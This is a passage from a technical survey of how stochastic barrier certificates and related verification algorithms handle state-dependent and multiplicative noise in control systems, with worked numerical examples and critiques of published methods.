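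In several dimensions, taking the largest variance of each coordinate separately can underestimate the noise in other directions. Suppose a gust pushes a banking aircraft along its lift with variance 1, and the bank angle stays within 30 degrees. The variance is then at most 0.25 sideways and 1 vertically. But at 30 degrees, a model with independent noises of those variances has a variance of only 0.81 in the direction of the push, where the real variance is 1. Independent noises with variances of 0.68 sideways and 1.18 vertically have the smallest total variance that is enough in every direction at every allowed bank angle. That total is 1.87, while the real total is always 1.

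Using an average covariance is also unsound. Jourdain and Pagès show that a single Gaussian gives every convex function at least as large a mean as a mixture of centred Gaussians does only if its covariance is at least as large as every component's, in the positive semidefinite order. A covariance estimated from measurements pooled from calm and rough conditions doesn't meet this requirement for the rough conditions.

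For a quadratic B, the noise need not be Gaussian, since only its mean and covariance affect the expectation. For other convex functions, the shape of the distribution matters. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (Guéant, 2026) describes a wider class of noise for which comparing covariances is enough. Noise in this class has the form G(x)w, where rotating w does not change its distribution, and some of it is heavy-tailed. Outside such classes, the general test is Strassen's theorem, by which the substitute noise dominates the real noise exactly when it has the same distribution as the real noise plus a disturbance whose mean is zero given any value of the real noise.

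The squared gust passes this test if the substitute noise has a suitable distribution. For a gust w with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the noise in the squared airspeed is 2Vw + w² − 1, where V is the airspeed without the gust. The noise at 30 m/s has the same distribution as the noise at 10 m/s plus an independent term with mean zero, so for convex B the model can use the noise from the highest airspeed at every airspeed. No Gaussian can replace the squared-gust noise for every convex B, however large its variance, because the convex function e^(0.6z) of the noise z has an infinite mean under the squared gust and a finite mean under any Gaussian.

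Guéant also shows that an engineer can't settle the question by comparing the noises one direction at a time. Suppose one noise lands on the three edge midpoints of a triangle with equal probability, and another lands on each corner with probability 1/6 and on the centre with probability 1/2. The second noise is more spread out when projected onto any line. Yet the convex function that is 0 at the centre and rises linearly to 1 on the edges has a mean of 1 under the first noise and 1/2 under the second.

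Substituting constant noise can make the guarantee much looser. Replacing the noise 0.1xw with 0.1w lowers the guarantee from 0.96 to 0.46. For a thruster whose error is proportional to the burn, the substitution applies the largest burn's error to every burn, which overstates the variance a hundredfold when the burn is a tenth of the maximum. It also rules out any infinite-horizon guarantee on a bounded safe set, because the model's noise never vanishes.

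Dividing the safe set into cells and using a separate constant covariance in each removes most of the loss. This is sound because the fourth barrier condition applies to each state separately. In the loop with noise 0.1xw and B = x², cells of width 0.1 give β = 0.0001 and a 50-step guarantee of 0.955. The tool must accept a different covariance in each cell.

### Non-convex certificates

The argument fails without convexity, because more noise does not always make a system less safe. Suppose the unsafe states form a strip from 0.9 to 1.1 and the mean next state is 0.8. Let B be 1 in the strip and 0 elsewhere. Its expected next value is then the probability of landing in the strip.

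| Standard deviation of the noise | Probability of landing in the strip |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.157 |
| 0.19 | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.078 |

If the real deviation is 0.1 and the engineer uses 1 to be cautious, the computed risk is half the real risk. Over ten steps, each with a mean of 0.8, the probability of avoiding the strip is 0.44 in the model but 0.18 in reality. The table also shows that checking only the smallest and largest noise levels is not enough, because the worst level is between them.

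Ordinary training does not ensure that a neural certificate is convex. Capping B at 1, which earlier made infinite expectations finite, also destroys convexity. For example, when the next state has mean 0.9, raising its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the expected value of min(x², 1) from 0.80 to 0.66.

Polynomial certificates also need a convexity check, because a sum of squares need not be convex. For example, (x² − 1)² has a local maximum at x = 0. Mazouz and colleagues assume that every sum of squares is convex when they design controllers. Their safety bounds still hold because their algorithm evaluates the barrier condition again after changing the controller. An engineer who used the same assumption to justify a larger covariance would have no such safeguard. A search over polynomials can enforce convexity by requiring yᵀ(∇²B)y to be a sum of squares in x and y together.

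Enforcing convexity limits what a certificate can prove. If a system may start on either side of an obstacle, some line segment between two initial states passes through an unsafe state. A convex B that is at most γ at both ends is also at most γ at that unsafe state, where it must be at least 1. So γ cannot be below 1, and the certificate proves nothing.

There is a substitute that doesn't require convexity. If no second derivative of B, in any direction at any state, exceeds λ, then for any noise with mean zero,

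E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(f(x)) + ½λ trace Σ(x).

The right side grows with the covariance, so an upper bound on the trace is enough. Cosner and colleagues use a bound of this kind for additive noise and call it relatively loose. For the strip, it is too loose to be useful. A function that has its minimum of 0 at 0.8 and reaches 1 at 0.9 needs a second derivative of at least 200 somewhere in between. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this makes the bound at least 1, while the true landing probability is 0.157.

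### Curvature in continuous time

Continuous time makes the question local. The noise enters the generator only through ½ tr(GGᵀ∇²B), so replacing GGᵀ by a larger constant S changes the generator at x by

½ tr((S − GGᵀ)∇²B).

This is non-negative if B curves upwards in every direction at x. Where B curves downwards in every direction, using the smallest covariance is sound, and using zero is always sound. If the curvature is mixed, a verifier can split ∇²B into its positive and negative parts, then apply the upper covariance bound to the positive part and the lower bound to the negative part.

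In one dimension, the generator is linear in G², so the worst case always lies at one end of the range of noise levels. Checking both ends in each cell is therefore enough for any B, unlike in the strip.

Using the upper bound on the noise where B curves downwards can badly underestimate the risk. For the geometric Brownian motion with a = 0.4 and σ = 1, the function |x|^0.2 gave a probability of 0.72 of ever reaching 1 from 0.2. If an engineer cautiously assumes σ = 1.5, the power of |x| with zero generator becomes 0.64, and the computed risk falls to 0.35. This figure is too low because noise pulls paths towards zero in this loop, and overstating the noise exaggerates that effect.

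Nishimura and Hoshino prove two results about a controller designed for one diffusion coefficient and used with another. Their models let the coefficient vary with the state but not with the control. The first concerns almost-sure safety, which they prove using B = 1/h, where h is a control barrier function. The guarantee still holds if, at every state, the curvature term ½ tr(GGᵀ∇²B) is no larger under the real noise than under the design noise.

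The second result concerns a probability. The controller must satisfy

Lh ≥ ½b‖∇h·G‖²

wherever h is at most μ, for some b > 0. The system then stays safe for ever with probability at least 1 − e^(−bμ) if it starts where h exceeds μ. Suppose the real noise lowers h through its curvature no more than the design noise does, and the part of the real noise that changes h is at most a times as strong, with a ≤ 1. The guarantee rises to

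1 − e^(−bμ/a²).

In their example, the safe set is x > 1, the total control input has magnitude at most 1, and the design noise is 0.1. The guarantee is 0.862 for any start more than about 0.01 from the boundary. If the real noise is 0.05, the same controller's guarantee rises to 0.9996. A controller designed for 0.05 would apply full control only within 0.0025 of the boundary, so overstating the noise makes the controller act earlier. The curvature of h causes no trouble here because h is linear near the boundary.

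### Coordinates in which the noise is constant

A change of coordinates can make the noise constant without overstating it. In one dimension, define

z = F(x) = ∫ dx / G(x).

Where the noise is strong, F is flat, and where the noise is weak, F is steep, so equal pushes in z correspond to pushes of size G in x. Applying Itô's formula gives

dz = (f/G − ½G′) dt + dW.

This is the Lamperti transform. *On the relation between transformations of SDEs and of associated Kolmogorov equations* (Dehò, De Vecchi and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions for it: G must be smooth enough, grow no faster than linearly, and not vanish on the interval. A kink in G, such as the one at x = 0 in G = 0.05 + 0.5|x|, is harmless. For this G, the safe set |x| ≤ 1 becomes |z| ≤ 4.8, with unit noise everywhere.

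In principle the transform does not loosen the bound. If B is a certificate in x, then B(F⁻¹(z)) is a certificate in z, because the generator takes the same value at corresponding points. The converse also holds. However, the transform can complicate the drift and the shape of the sets, and the transformed certificate may fall outside the class of functions that the tool can search over.

For geometric Brownian motion, y = ln x is convenient and gives

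dy = (a − σ²/2) dt + σ dW,

in which both drift and noise are constant. With a = 0.4 and σ = 1, the start x = 0.2 becomes y = −1.61 and the unsafe states become y ≥ 0. The exponential e^(0.2y) has zero generator and recovers the exact risk of 0.72. Euler steps in y also reproduce the distribution at the sampling times exactly, which Euler steps in x do not.

The new coordinates move x = 0, where the noise vanishes, to y = −∞, so the safe set becomes unbounded, but cell-based software needs a bounded one. Cutting the set off at x = 0.001 and treating that point as a goal ignores the 25% of paths that would later return from there to 1. If the safe set extends to both sides of zero, each side needs its own coordinates, and a small constant drift across zero becomes very large near zero. For example, a drift of 0.05 in x adds 0.05/x to the drift of y, which is 50 at x = 0.001.

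If the noise vanishes like √x, with G = σ√x, the new coordinate z = 2√x/σ is finite at zero, but a drift of f in x becomes (2f/σ² − ½)/z in the new coordinate. By the ratio test for almost-sure safety, the path never reaches zero if f is constant and at least σ²/2. An additive-noise tool would still have to handle a drift that is unbounded near zero. *A numerical study of a PDE-ODE system with a stochastic dynamical boundary* (2024) uses the transform on a bounded interval because standard numerical schemes fail to keep the variable inside its limits.

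Control-dependent noise is poorly suited to a change of coordinates. If G = sπ(x), the new coordinates depend on the network, so they change whenever it is retrained. They also fail wherever the network outputs zero, as many controllers do at their target state.

Several dimensions impose a stricter condition. Aït-Sahalia (2008), in *Closed-form likelihood expansions for multivariate diffusions*, calls a process reducible if an invertible change of coordinates turns its noise matrix into the identity. The derivatives of the new coordinates must then form the matrix G⁻¹. Since mixed second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, this requires

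∂[G⁻¹]ᵢⱼ/∂xₖ = ∂[G⁻¹]ᵢₖ/∂xⱼ

for all i, j and k. Aït-Sahalia proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient when every state has noise in every direction. If G is diagonal, each entry Gᵢᵢ may depend only on its own state xᵢ. Geometric Brownian motion with a separate noise source in each coordinate therefore qualifies. An aircraft whose airspeed and pitch rate have separate noise sources does not, if the pitch noise grows with airspeed. *Likelihood-based inference for correlated diffusions* (2007) shows that correlation between the sources need not prevent the transform, provided that the strength of each state's noise depends only on that state.

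Mechanical systems often fall outside this theorem because noise acts on velocities but not on positions. This structure can make it easier to obtain constant noise. Suppose an aircraft has altitude q and vertical speed v, and turbulence of strength g(q) acts only on v. The variable z = v/g(q) then has unit noise, because q has no noise of its own and the ordinary chain rule applies to it. The change of variable adds a drift term, −v²g′(q)/g(q)², and turns a fixed limit on v into a limit on z that varies with altitude.

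In discrete time, the transform works only for special forms. If x⁺ = f(x)·w, with f and w both positive, then

ln x⁺ = ln f(x) + ln w,

and the noise in the logarithm has the same distribution at every state. Let f(x) = 0.9x, and let w have mean 1 and a Gaussian logarithm with standard deviation 0.5. With unsafe states x ≥ 1 and a start at 0.2, an exponential function of ln x certifies safety with probability at least 0.948 at every horizon. The function x² grows by 4% per step.

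If w is Gaussian, the loop that multiplies x by 0.9 + 0.5w can make x negative, where ln x is undefined. ln|x| still has additive noise, though not Gaussian noise, which is enough if the unsafe set is symmetric about zero. For a general next state f(x) + G(x)w, applying F to a finite jump distorts the noise by an amount that depends on x, because the Lamperti formula removes the state dependence only for infinitesimal steps.

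### A bounded disturbance that varies with the state

A different repair discards the distribution of the noise except for one probability. Choose a limit k, and let p be the probability that w exceeds k in size. A worst-case method then checks that the system stays safe for H steps under every disturbance G(x)w with ‖w‖ ≤ k. If it does, the system can fail only when at least one draw exceeds the limit, so

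probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − p)^H ≥ 1 − pH.

The same argument covers state-dependent noise, because the size of the disturbance varies with x but p does not. The proof does not require the noise to be Gaussian or have zero mean, or B to be convex. If the distribution of w itself changes with the state, the proof still holds as long as we choose a limit for each state so that the noise exceeds it with probability at most p.

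For Gaussian noise, k grows slowly with the horizon. To keep the total probability lost to at most 1%, k must be 3.7 over 50 steps, 4.75 over 5,000 and 5.6 over 500,000. An engineer who knows only the variance must use Chebyshev's inequality, which requires k = 71 for 50 steps.

*Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods* (Gleason, Vinod and Oishi, 2017) develops this approach for additive noise to avoid gridding the states, inputs and disturbances. The algorithm works backwards from the target. At each step it shrinks the current set by the disturbance set, then finds the safe states from which some input reaches the shrunken set. When the disturbance is G(x)w, the correct shrinkage depends on x, so the algorithm must either use the largest disturbance everywhere or treat the states cell by cell.

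The method is very conservative when noise accumulates, because it allows the worst admissible disturbance at every step. In the loop 0.9x + 0.1xw, accepting a 5% chance that the noise exceeds its bound k within 50 steps requires k = 3.28. The state can then grow by a factor of 1.228 per step, so a state starting at 0.2 can pass 1 at the eighth step. The worst-case check therefore fails, although the barrier x² certifies a safety probability of 0.96 for every horizon.

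With strong feedback and weak noise, the comparison reverses. Suppose an actuator with a 5% error applies u = −0.5x to the plant x⁺ = x + u(1 + 0.05w). No disturbance of up to 20 standard deviations can increase |x|, so for Gaussian w the probability of failure within 50 steps is below 10⁻⁸⁰. From |x| ≤ 0.2, the barrier function x² guarantees a safety probability of only 0.96. The Gaussian model is not credible at 20 standard deviations, but even counting every disturbance beyond 5 standard deviations as a failure gives a failure bound of only 0.00003.

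Truncation can also support an ordinary barrier certificate. The engineer computes β from the distribution of w conditional on ‖w‖ ≤ k, and the guarantee becomes

1 − (γ + βH) − pH.

Truncating the noise makes the expectation of an exponential B finite, and B must then satisfy its conditions only at states the system can reach under the truncated noise. Without the last term, the result would apply only to the system with truncated noise.

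Shorter time steps make the worst-case check harder to pass. With steps of length Δt and constant G, each disturbance can reach kG√Δt, so the largest total disturbance over a time T is kGT/√Δt. For T = 1 and Δt = 0.01 this is 10kG, while the standard deviation of the actual random total is G. As Δt tends to zero, the worst case grows without limit, so the method has no direct counterpart for a stochastic differential equation.

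## Published algorithms: which steps of the computation need additive noise

An engineer who does not want to change the model can change the algorithm instead. Discrete-time methods all bound the expected increase E[B(x⁺) | x] − B(x) over whole cells of states, since no computer can check the states one by one. They differ in how they evaluate the expectation, and most rely on additive noise at only one or two steps.

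### Bound propagation over cells of state and noise

Mathiesen and colleagues represent B by a neural network and divide both the state space and the range of the noise into cells. They compute β for the model x⁺ = F(x) + v.

1. Take one cell of states and one cell of noise values. CROWN, an algorithm that passes linear bounds backwards through a network, finds a linear function of x and v that is never below B(F(x) + v) on this pair of cells.
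2. Average that function over the noise cell. Since it is linear in v, the average depends only on the probability of the cell and the integral of v over it.
3. Add the averages for all noise cells. The sum is a linear function of x that is never below E[B(x⁺) | x].
4. Subtract a linear lower bound on B(x) and maximise the difference over the cell of states, which is a linear program. The largest result over all safe cells is β.

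The proof needs only the joint linear bound from step 1, so it also holds when the noise enters the next state F(x,v) in any continuous way. Mathiesen and colleagues note this and warn that the bounds become more conservative.

With noise G(x)w, the extra conservatism comes from products of state and noise. Adding v to F(x) creates no new error because addition is linear, but no linear function equals the product xw over a whole cell. On a cell of width Δx in the state and Δw in the noise, the standard linear upper bound on xw is exact along two edges and too high by ΔxΔw at the opposite corner. For noise of 0.5xw, with x between 0.9 and 1 and w between 1 and 2, this bound overstates the next state by up to 0.05. Halving either width halves the maximum error. Actuator noise sπ(x)w creates error in the same way, but the software must first bound π over the cell.

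Keeping the noise in the form G(x)w, with w a standard random vector, makes the probabilities and integrals in step 2 the same for every state, so the software computes them only once. Training requires no changes either, because the loss function averages B over sampled disturbances, and sampled values of w can also be passed through F(x,w).

The treatment of large disturbances must change when noise depends on the state. Gaussian noise requires noise cells of infinite size, on which a linear bound may not exist. Mathiesen and colleagues avoid these cells by setting B to zero outside the modelled region X. They can then ignore any disturbance larger than the width of X, because it always carries the system out of X. This argument fails for noise of 0.5xw, because a large w has little effect when x is near zero. If X is |x| ≤ 2, a disturbance of w = 300 takes x = 0.01 only to about 1.5, and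 no finite range of w contains all the disturbances that can leave the system in X. A sound alternative is to choose a limit k and add to β the probability that |w| exceeds k, times the largest value of B. If B is at most 1 and k = 5, this adds about 0.0000006 per step.

Setting B to zero outside X causes a second problem, which also affects additive noise. The paper defines safety as staying in a safe set inside X, so a jump out of X is a failure, but with B = 0 there, the certificate does not count that jump as a failure. If every failure skipped the unsafe states in X and landed outside X, then B = 0 on the safe set would pass every check and certify safety with probability 1. The error is negligible when the noise is small compared with the distance from the safe set to the edge of X, but not in the loop with noise of 0.5xw, where 1.4% of steps from x = 1 land beyond 2. Setting B to 1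 outside X removes the problem.

### Sum-of-squares programs

A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, and a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, can search for such a polynomial. Mazouz and colleagues (2022) write all the barrier conditions in this form for a system made up of a neural network plus Gaussian noise with constant covariance. Since a network is not a polynomial, they replace its output on each cell with a free variable y, which may take any value between linear lower and upper bounds on the network. The fourth barrier condition must hold for every such y.

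This works only if E[B(y + v)] is a polynomial in y, and it is one because the moments of v are constants. With noise G(x)w, the moments vary with x. If G is a polynomial, the expectation is still a polynomial, but its degree is higher. For example, if B has degree 4 and G is quadratic, the expectation has degree 8. If G contains the network π, the expectation is no longer a polynomial in x, and the solver cannot accept it.

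A network in the noise can be handled the same way as one in the drift, by introducing another free variable z for G(x), with linear bounds on each cell. For B(x) = x⁴, the expectation becomes y⁴ + 6y²z² + 3z⁴, a polynomial in y and z of the same degree as B. The extra variables make the program larger. For a two-dimensional system and constraints of degree 4, the main matrix in each constraint grows from 15 rows to 28 if G is diagonal, and to 45 if all four entries of G vary.

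Using separate variables for drift and noise can also loosen the bound. With an actuator error, the next state is x + u(1 + sw), so the same command u sets both its mean and its spread. Suppose s = 0.5 and the network's output lies between −0.9x and −0.7x on some cell with x > 0. If y and z vary independently, the worst case combines the drift from u = −0.7x with the noise from u = −0.9x, and the bound on the expected next value of x² is 0.2925x². Using u alone as the free variable gives 0.2125x², which is the true maximum over that range of commands.

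Mazouz and colleagues also remark that their matrix g, which multiplies the control input, may depend on the state or be a neural network. Even then, the noise in their model remains additive.

Their controller design also relies on additive noise. Where the certificate is too weak, a linear program picks the input that brings the expected next state closest to the lowest point of B. This is reasonable if the input does not affect the noise. But for the plant x⁺ = 2.1x + u(1 + 0.5w) with B = x², the program would choose u = −2.1x, which makes the mean zero but increases x² by 10% per step on average. The input u = −1.68x leaves the mean at 0.42x but reduces x² by 12% on average. It is therefore better to minimise the expected value of B, which is still a convex problem for a quadratic B and noise linear in the input.

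A more recent method from the same group allows state-dependent noise from the start. In *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) let the next state f(x,u,w) be any polynomial in all three arguments. They assume that the noise has a closed-form moment generating function, which gives every moment. Their certificate R(x,i) is a lower bound, up to small corrections, on the probability of reaching the goal safely when i steps remain. It must satisfy a condition relating R at one step to the expected value of R at the next. If the controller is polynomial, that expectation is a polynomial in x with known coefficients.

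The squared gust fits this model exactly because (V + w)² is a polynomial in the gust w. A certificate of degree 4 in the squared airspeed needs the moments of w up to order 8, which have simple formulas when w is Gaussian. A neural controller does not fit directly. For dynamics that are not polynomial, Mazouz and colleagues suggest piecewise convex relaxations, which would bring back free variables like y and z.

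### Piecewise constant barriers

The expectation is much simpler if B is constant on each cell. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) gives B the value bᵢ on cell i of the safe set and 1 everywhere else. The expected next value of B is then the sum over all cells of bⱼ times the probability of landing in cell j, plus the probability of leaving the safe set. The noise enters only through the transition kernel, which gives the probability of landing in a given set at the next step from the current state.

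The kernel varies within a cell, so the software works with a lower and an upper bound for each pair of cells and assumes the worst combination. Suppose that from some cell the system can land in three places:

| Destination | Value of B | Probability of landing there | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell far from danger | 0.1 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Cell near danger | 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
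| Unsafe states | 1 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |

The worst case gives as much probability as possible to the highest values of B and the rest to the lowest. The expected next value of B is then 0.265. If B is 0.25 in the current cell, that cell contributes an increase of 0.015. Mazouz and colleagues show that a linear program can find the best values bᵢ against all such worst cases.

None of these steps needs additive noise, and the model is the general f(x,v), but the engineer still has to find bounds on the kernel. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) computes these bounds from a formula that does need additive noise. It designs the controller along with the barrier for the system f(x,u) + w, where w is Gaussian with constant covariance Σ.

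The formula depends on a change of coordinates. Let V be the matrix of eigenvectors of Σ and Γ the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues. Multiplying the state by Γ^(−1/2)Vᵀ turns the noise into independent standard Gaussians. If every cell is a box in the new coordinates, the probability of landing in it is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, one per coordinate. The software bounds this product by functions that are linear in the state and the input.

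If the noise changes only in size along fixed axes, the product survives. With standard deviation σᵢ(x) in coordinate i, the probability of landing between l and h in that coordinate is

Φ((h − fᵢ(x))/σᵢ(x)) − Φ((l − fᵢ(x))/σᵢ(x)),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The software has to bound this over the whole range of σᵢ in the cell, including the interior. For the unsafe strip from 0.9 to 1.1, the landing probability was highest at an intermediate noise level.

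If the direction of the noise changes with the state, the product formula fails. A linear change of coordinates can make two different covariances diagonal at once, but generally not three. For an aircraft with some background noise in every direction, three different bank angles are enough to rule out a common transformation. The error can be large. Suppose two noises have mean zero and correlation 0.8, and the unsafe set is the states where both are positive. The product formula gives a probability of 0.25, but the true value is 0.40.

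A simple fix uses only the probabilities p and q for the separate coordinates. For any correlation, the probability of landing in the box is at least max(0, p + q − 1) and at most min(p, q). In the example, these bounds give a range from 0 to 0.5, which is sound but wide.

The paper's abstract and model specify additive noise, although its conclusion states that the approach "handles non-additive dynamics". According to two remarks in the paper, the method needs only a computable kernel or a computable bound on it, and the linear bounds exist for any continuous and differentiable kernel. The optimisation would therefore work with state-dependent noise, but the paper does not derive kernel bounds for it.

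Purely multiplicative noise can also violate the continuity requirement. In the loop x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1xw, suppose two cells meet at x = 0. The system almost certainly lands in the upper cell from a state just above zero and almost certainly doesn't from a state just below it, so the kernel jumps at x = 0. Moving the grid so that x = 0 lies inside a cell removes the jump, because the system then almost certainly stays in that cell from states just above or below zero.

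Control-dependent noise is easier to handle with this method than in a neural feedback loop. The method's controllers apply one fixed input throughout each cell, so noise that depends only on the input has the same distribution everywhere in the cell. A neural network's output varies within a cell, and the noise distribution varies with it.

### Noise partitioning

Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning*, bound the kernel without a formula for it. Their system is x⁺ = f(x,w), where the noise w can enter in any way. To bound the probability of moving from a cell q to a cell q′, they divide the range of w into pieces. For each piece c, they compute the set of all next states f(x,w) with x in q and w in c.

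- If the image lies entirely inside q′, every disturbance in c takes every state of q into q′. The probability of c counts towards the lower bound.
- If the image touches q′ at all, some disturbance in c may take some state of q into q′. The probability of c counts towards the upper bound.

Summing over all pieces gives both bounds. They hold for any division of the noise, although a poor division makes them loose. They also hold if the software computes a set larger than the true image, as it usually must for nonlinear systems.

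Equation 4b, the upper bound, mistakenly sums over the pieces whose image misses q′. It should sum over those whose image touches q′, as the proof below it does. The paper repeats the misprint where it defines the best division of the noise.

For common forms of noise, three pieces per coordinate are enough, and Skovbekk and colleagues calculate the cut points. Suppose that in one coordinate the target cell is the interval from A to B, and that f maps the current cell to the interval from C to D before the noise acts. The table shows which disturbances count towards each bound.

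| Noise | Counts towards the lower bound | Counts towards the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, f(x) + w | w between A − C and B − D | w between A − D and B − C |
| Multiplicative, f(x)·w, all quantities positive | w between A/C and B/D | w between A/D and B/C |

If the first number in a range exceeds the second, the bound is zero. The paper's several cases for the lower bound under additive noise all reduce to this formula when D − C replaces the width of the image.

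The multiplicative formulas follow from the extreme states of the cell. A disturbance w maps the whole interval from C to D into the target if Cw is at least A and Dw is at most B. It maps at least part of the interval into the target if Dw is at least A and Cw is at most B.

Suppose the target is [1, 2], the image before noise is [1, 1.5], and w is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The lower bound is the probability that w lies between 1 and 1.33, which is 0.50. The upper bound is the probability that w lies between 0.67 and 2, which is 1.00 to two decimal places. (The misprinted formula would give an upper bound of 0.0004.) The range is wide, but it is almost exact, because a state whose image is 1 has an even chance of falling below the target and a state whose image is 1.5 lands in it with probability 0.999. Splitting the cell of states narrows the range. For images between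 1.25 and 1.5, the lower bound rises to 0.98.

An engineer who fits additive noise at f(x) = 1 would use a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere. When f(x) is between 3 and 3.2 and the target is the interval from 3.4 to 4, the additive formula gives an upper bound of 0.023 on the transition probability. The correct formula gives 0.27, and the true probability is 0.26 when f(x) = 3.2. A certificate that uses the additive bound can therefore understate this probability by a factor of about 11.

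The cut points for multiplicative noise require positive images and positive noise. A cell that contains x = 0 needs separate treatment because multiplicative noise does not move that point, so the cell's lower bound is zero for every target that does not contain zero. Gaussian w can also be negative, which reverses the order of the interval, so the software has to add a piece for the negative values.

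The three-piece result also assumes that each noise component affects only its own coordinate, that the next state rises or falls steadily with the noise, and that the components are uncorrelated. Multiplying the probabilities for separate coordinates requires the components to be independent. Uncorrelated components are independent if the noise is jointly Gaussian, but not in general.

The general theorem still applies when one noise source drives several states. Suppose a gust pushes a banked aircraft along its lift with a strength between 1 and 2, and the bank angle is between 20 and 30 degrees. The sideways push is then between 0.34 and 1.0, and the vertical push is between 0.87 and 1.88. The box formed by these two ranges contains combinations that no single gust can produce, but the bounds remain sound and tighten as the pieces shrink. Only the gust strength needs to be divided, even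 though it affects two states.

The method also handles sensor noise that passes through the network, without needing a noise matrix. For a cell of states and a region of sensor noise values, bound propagation gives bounds on the network's output over all possible measurements, and the plant model maps these bounds to a set of next states.

Skovbekk and colleagues use the bounds to build an interval Markov chain, a finite model in which each transition probability is known only to within an interval. They then work backwards from the goal to compute the lowest and highest probability of success for each cell. The 2024 method for piecewise constant barriers can use the same kernel bounds, so noise partitioning supplies the step missing from that method.

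Wide noise can make the lower bounds for individual target cells very small, because the image of a cell spreads over many targets and rarely fits into one. For images between 1 and 1.1 and the same multiplicative noise, the lower bounds for the targets [0.9, 1.0], [1.0, 1.1] and [1.1, 1.2] add up to 0.02, while the lower bound for the combined target [0.9, 1.2] is 0.66. Skovbekk and colleagues therefore merge target cells and recompute the bounds, which improves the result without a finer grid.

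### Grids with a Lipschitz margin

Another approach is to check the barrier condition only at grid points and require a margin there that covers the states in between. Mathiesen and colleagues cite Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, who used Lipschitz constants (bounds on how fast a function can change) to verify the stability of stochastic systems. Žikelić and colleagues later trained neural controllers with reach-avoid supermartingales, as Mazouz and colleagues note.

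Let x̃ be a grid point and x a state within a distance τ of it. If B has Lipschitz constant L_B, then E[B(x⁺)] differs between the two states by at most

L_B · E‖F(x,w) − F(x̃,w)‖.

With additive noise, w cancels from the difference, and the bound is L_B L_f τ, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the drift. With noise G(x)w, w does not cancel, and the difference for a given w is at most (L_f + L_G‖w‖)τ, where L_G is the Lipschitz constant of G. If w is Gaussian, no single Lipschitz constant holds for every disturbance, so a method that needs one cannot be used.

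The inequality contains an average over w, so the average of the Lipschitz constant is enough. For the loop 0.9x + 0.5xw, the constant for a given disturbance is |0.9 + 0.5w|, and its mean is 0.914, only slightly above the 0.9 of the loop without noise. If the engineer cuts the noise off at five standard deviations and uses the worst case, the constant is 3.4. Since B can also change between x̃ and x, the margin is proportional to 1 plus the constant. The worst-case version therefore needs a grid 2.3 times as fine, or 28 times as many points in four dimensions. The engineer must also add the probability of the tail beyond five standard deviations.

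An average Lipschitz constant covers the states between grid points, but the software still has to bound the expectation at each grid point. Unbounded multiplicative noise can carry the system far outside the region where B was trained or checked. Capping B at 1 and setting it to 1 outside that region solves this problem, as it does in bound propagation. Mathiesen and colleagues describe Lipschitz methods as scalable to large networks but generally very conservative.

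### Verifiers for continuous time

In continuous time, the software has to bound the generator, ∇B·f + ½ tr(GGᵀ∇²B), over each cell. If G is constant, the second term needs only bounds on the second derivatives of B. If G varies, the software also has to bound GGᵀ and take the worst product of the two ranges for each pair of entries.

Neustroev and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds for each quantity in turn. They require both drift and noise to have continuous derivatives, so the controller must use smooth activations rather than rectified linear ones, whose slope jumps.

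Interval arithmetic treats the factors in a product as unrelated, which matters where multiplicative noise vanishes. Take dx = −x dt + 0.5x dW with B = x². The generator is −1.75x², which is never positive. On a cell from a to b with a > 0, interval arithmetic bounds it by −2a² + 0.25b², which is negative only if b is less than 2.83a. Cells whose width grows in proportion to x can meet this condition, and seven of them cover the range from 0.001 to 1. But no finite number of them reaches x = 0, and on a cell from 0 to b the bound is 0.25b². It is usually best to accept this small positive value. With b = 0.01, β = 0.000025, which lowers the guarantee over 100 time units by only 0.0025.

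One can also compute the noise term without finding every second derivative. If gᵣ is the column of G for noise source r, the trace equals the sum over all sources of gᵣᵀ(∇²B)gᵣ, the second derivative of B in the direction gᵣ. A system with ten states and one noise source needs one second directional derivative per cell instead of 55 distinct entries of ∇²B. This form includes the mixed derivatives, so it avoids the errors of the diagonal formula.

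In *Stochastic Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Zhang, Tayal and colleagues train a neural network h that is positive inside the safe set, for systems with a constant noise matrix. For smooth networks, they enforce Lipschitz bounds on h and its first and second derivatives, so that checks at finitely many points cover the whole state space. They also describe a version in which a solver searches for violations during training.

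When G is constant, the noise term changes between two points only because the second derivatives do. When G varies, the term also changes because GGᵀ does, so the margin requires a bound on the size of the second derivatives as well as on how fast they change. Suppose that h″ is at most 4 in size and has Lipschitz constant 10. For constant noise with G = 0.5, the noise term has Lipschitz constant 1.25. For G = 0.5x on |x| ≤ 1, where the noise is weaker everywhere except at x = ±1, the constant can be as high as 2.25, so the training points may have to be almost twice as close together.

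A network with rectified linear activations is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except at the kinks. A verifier that sets the noise term to zero would be wrong. For B = |x| and dx = dW, the generator is zero on both sides of x = 0, but if the path starts at zero, the mean of |x| after time t is about 0.80√t. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions for such networks from Tanaka's formula, which adds the missing contribution through the local time at the kink.

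With state-dependent noise, this contribution varies along the kink. It is proportional to the variance of the noise across the kink, so it is zero where the noise vanishes or runs parallel to the kink. With a constant noise matrix, one calculation is enough for each flat kink, but a varying matrix has to be checked or bounded along the whole kink.

Control-dependent noise affects a different step, the quadratic program that controllers based on such a function h usually solve at each moment to choose the input u. The program's constraint is usually linear in u, but noise proportional to u adds a term to the generator that is proportional to u² times the curvature of h. Where h curves downwards, the constraint remains convex but is no longer linear. Where h curves upwards, the permitted inputs may form two separate ranges, which a standard quadratic program cannot represent.

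### Noise assumptions compared

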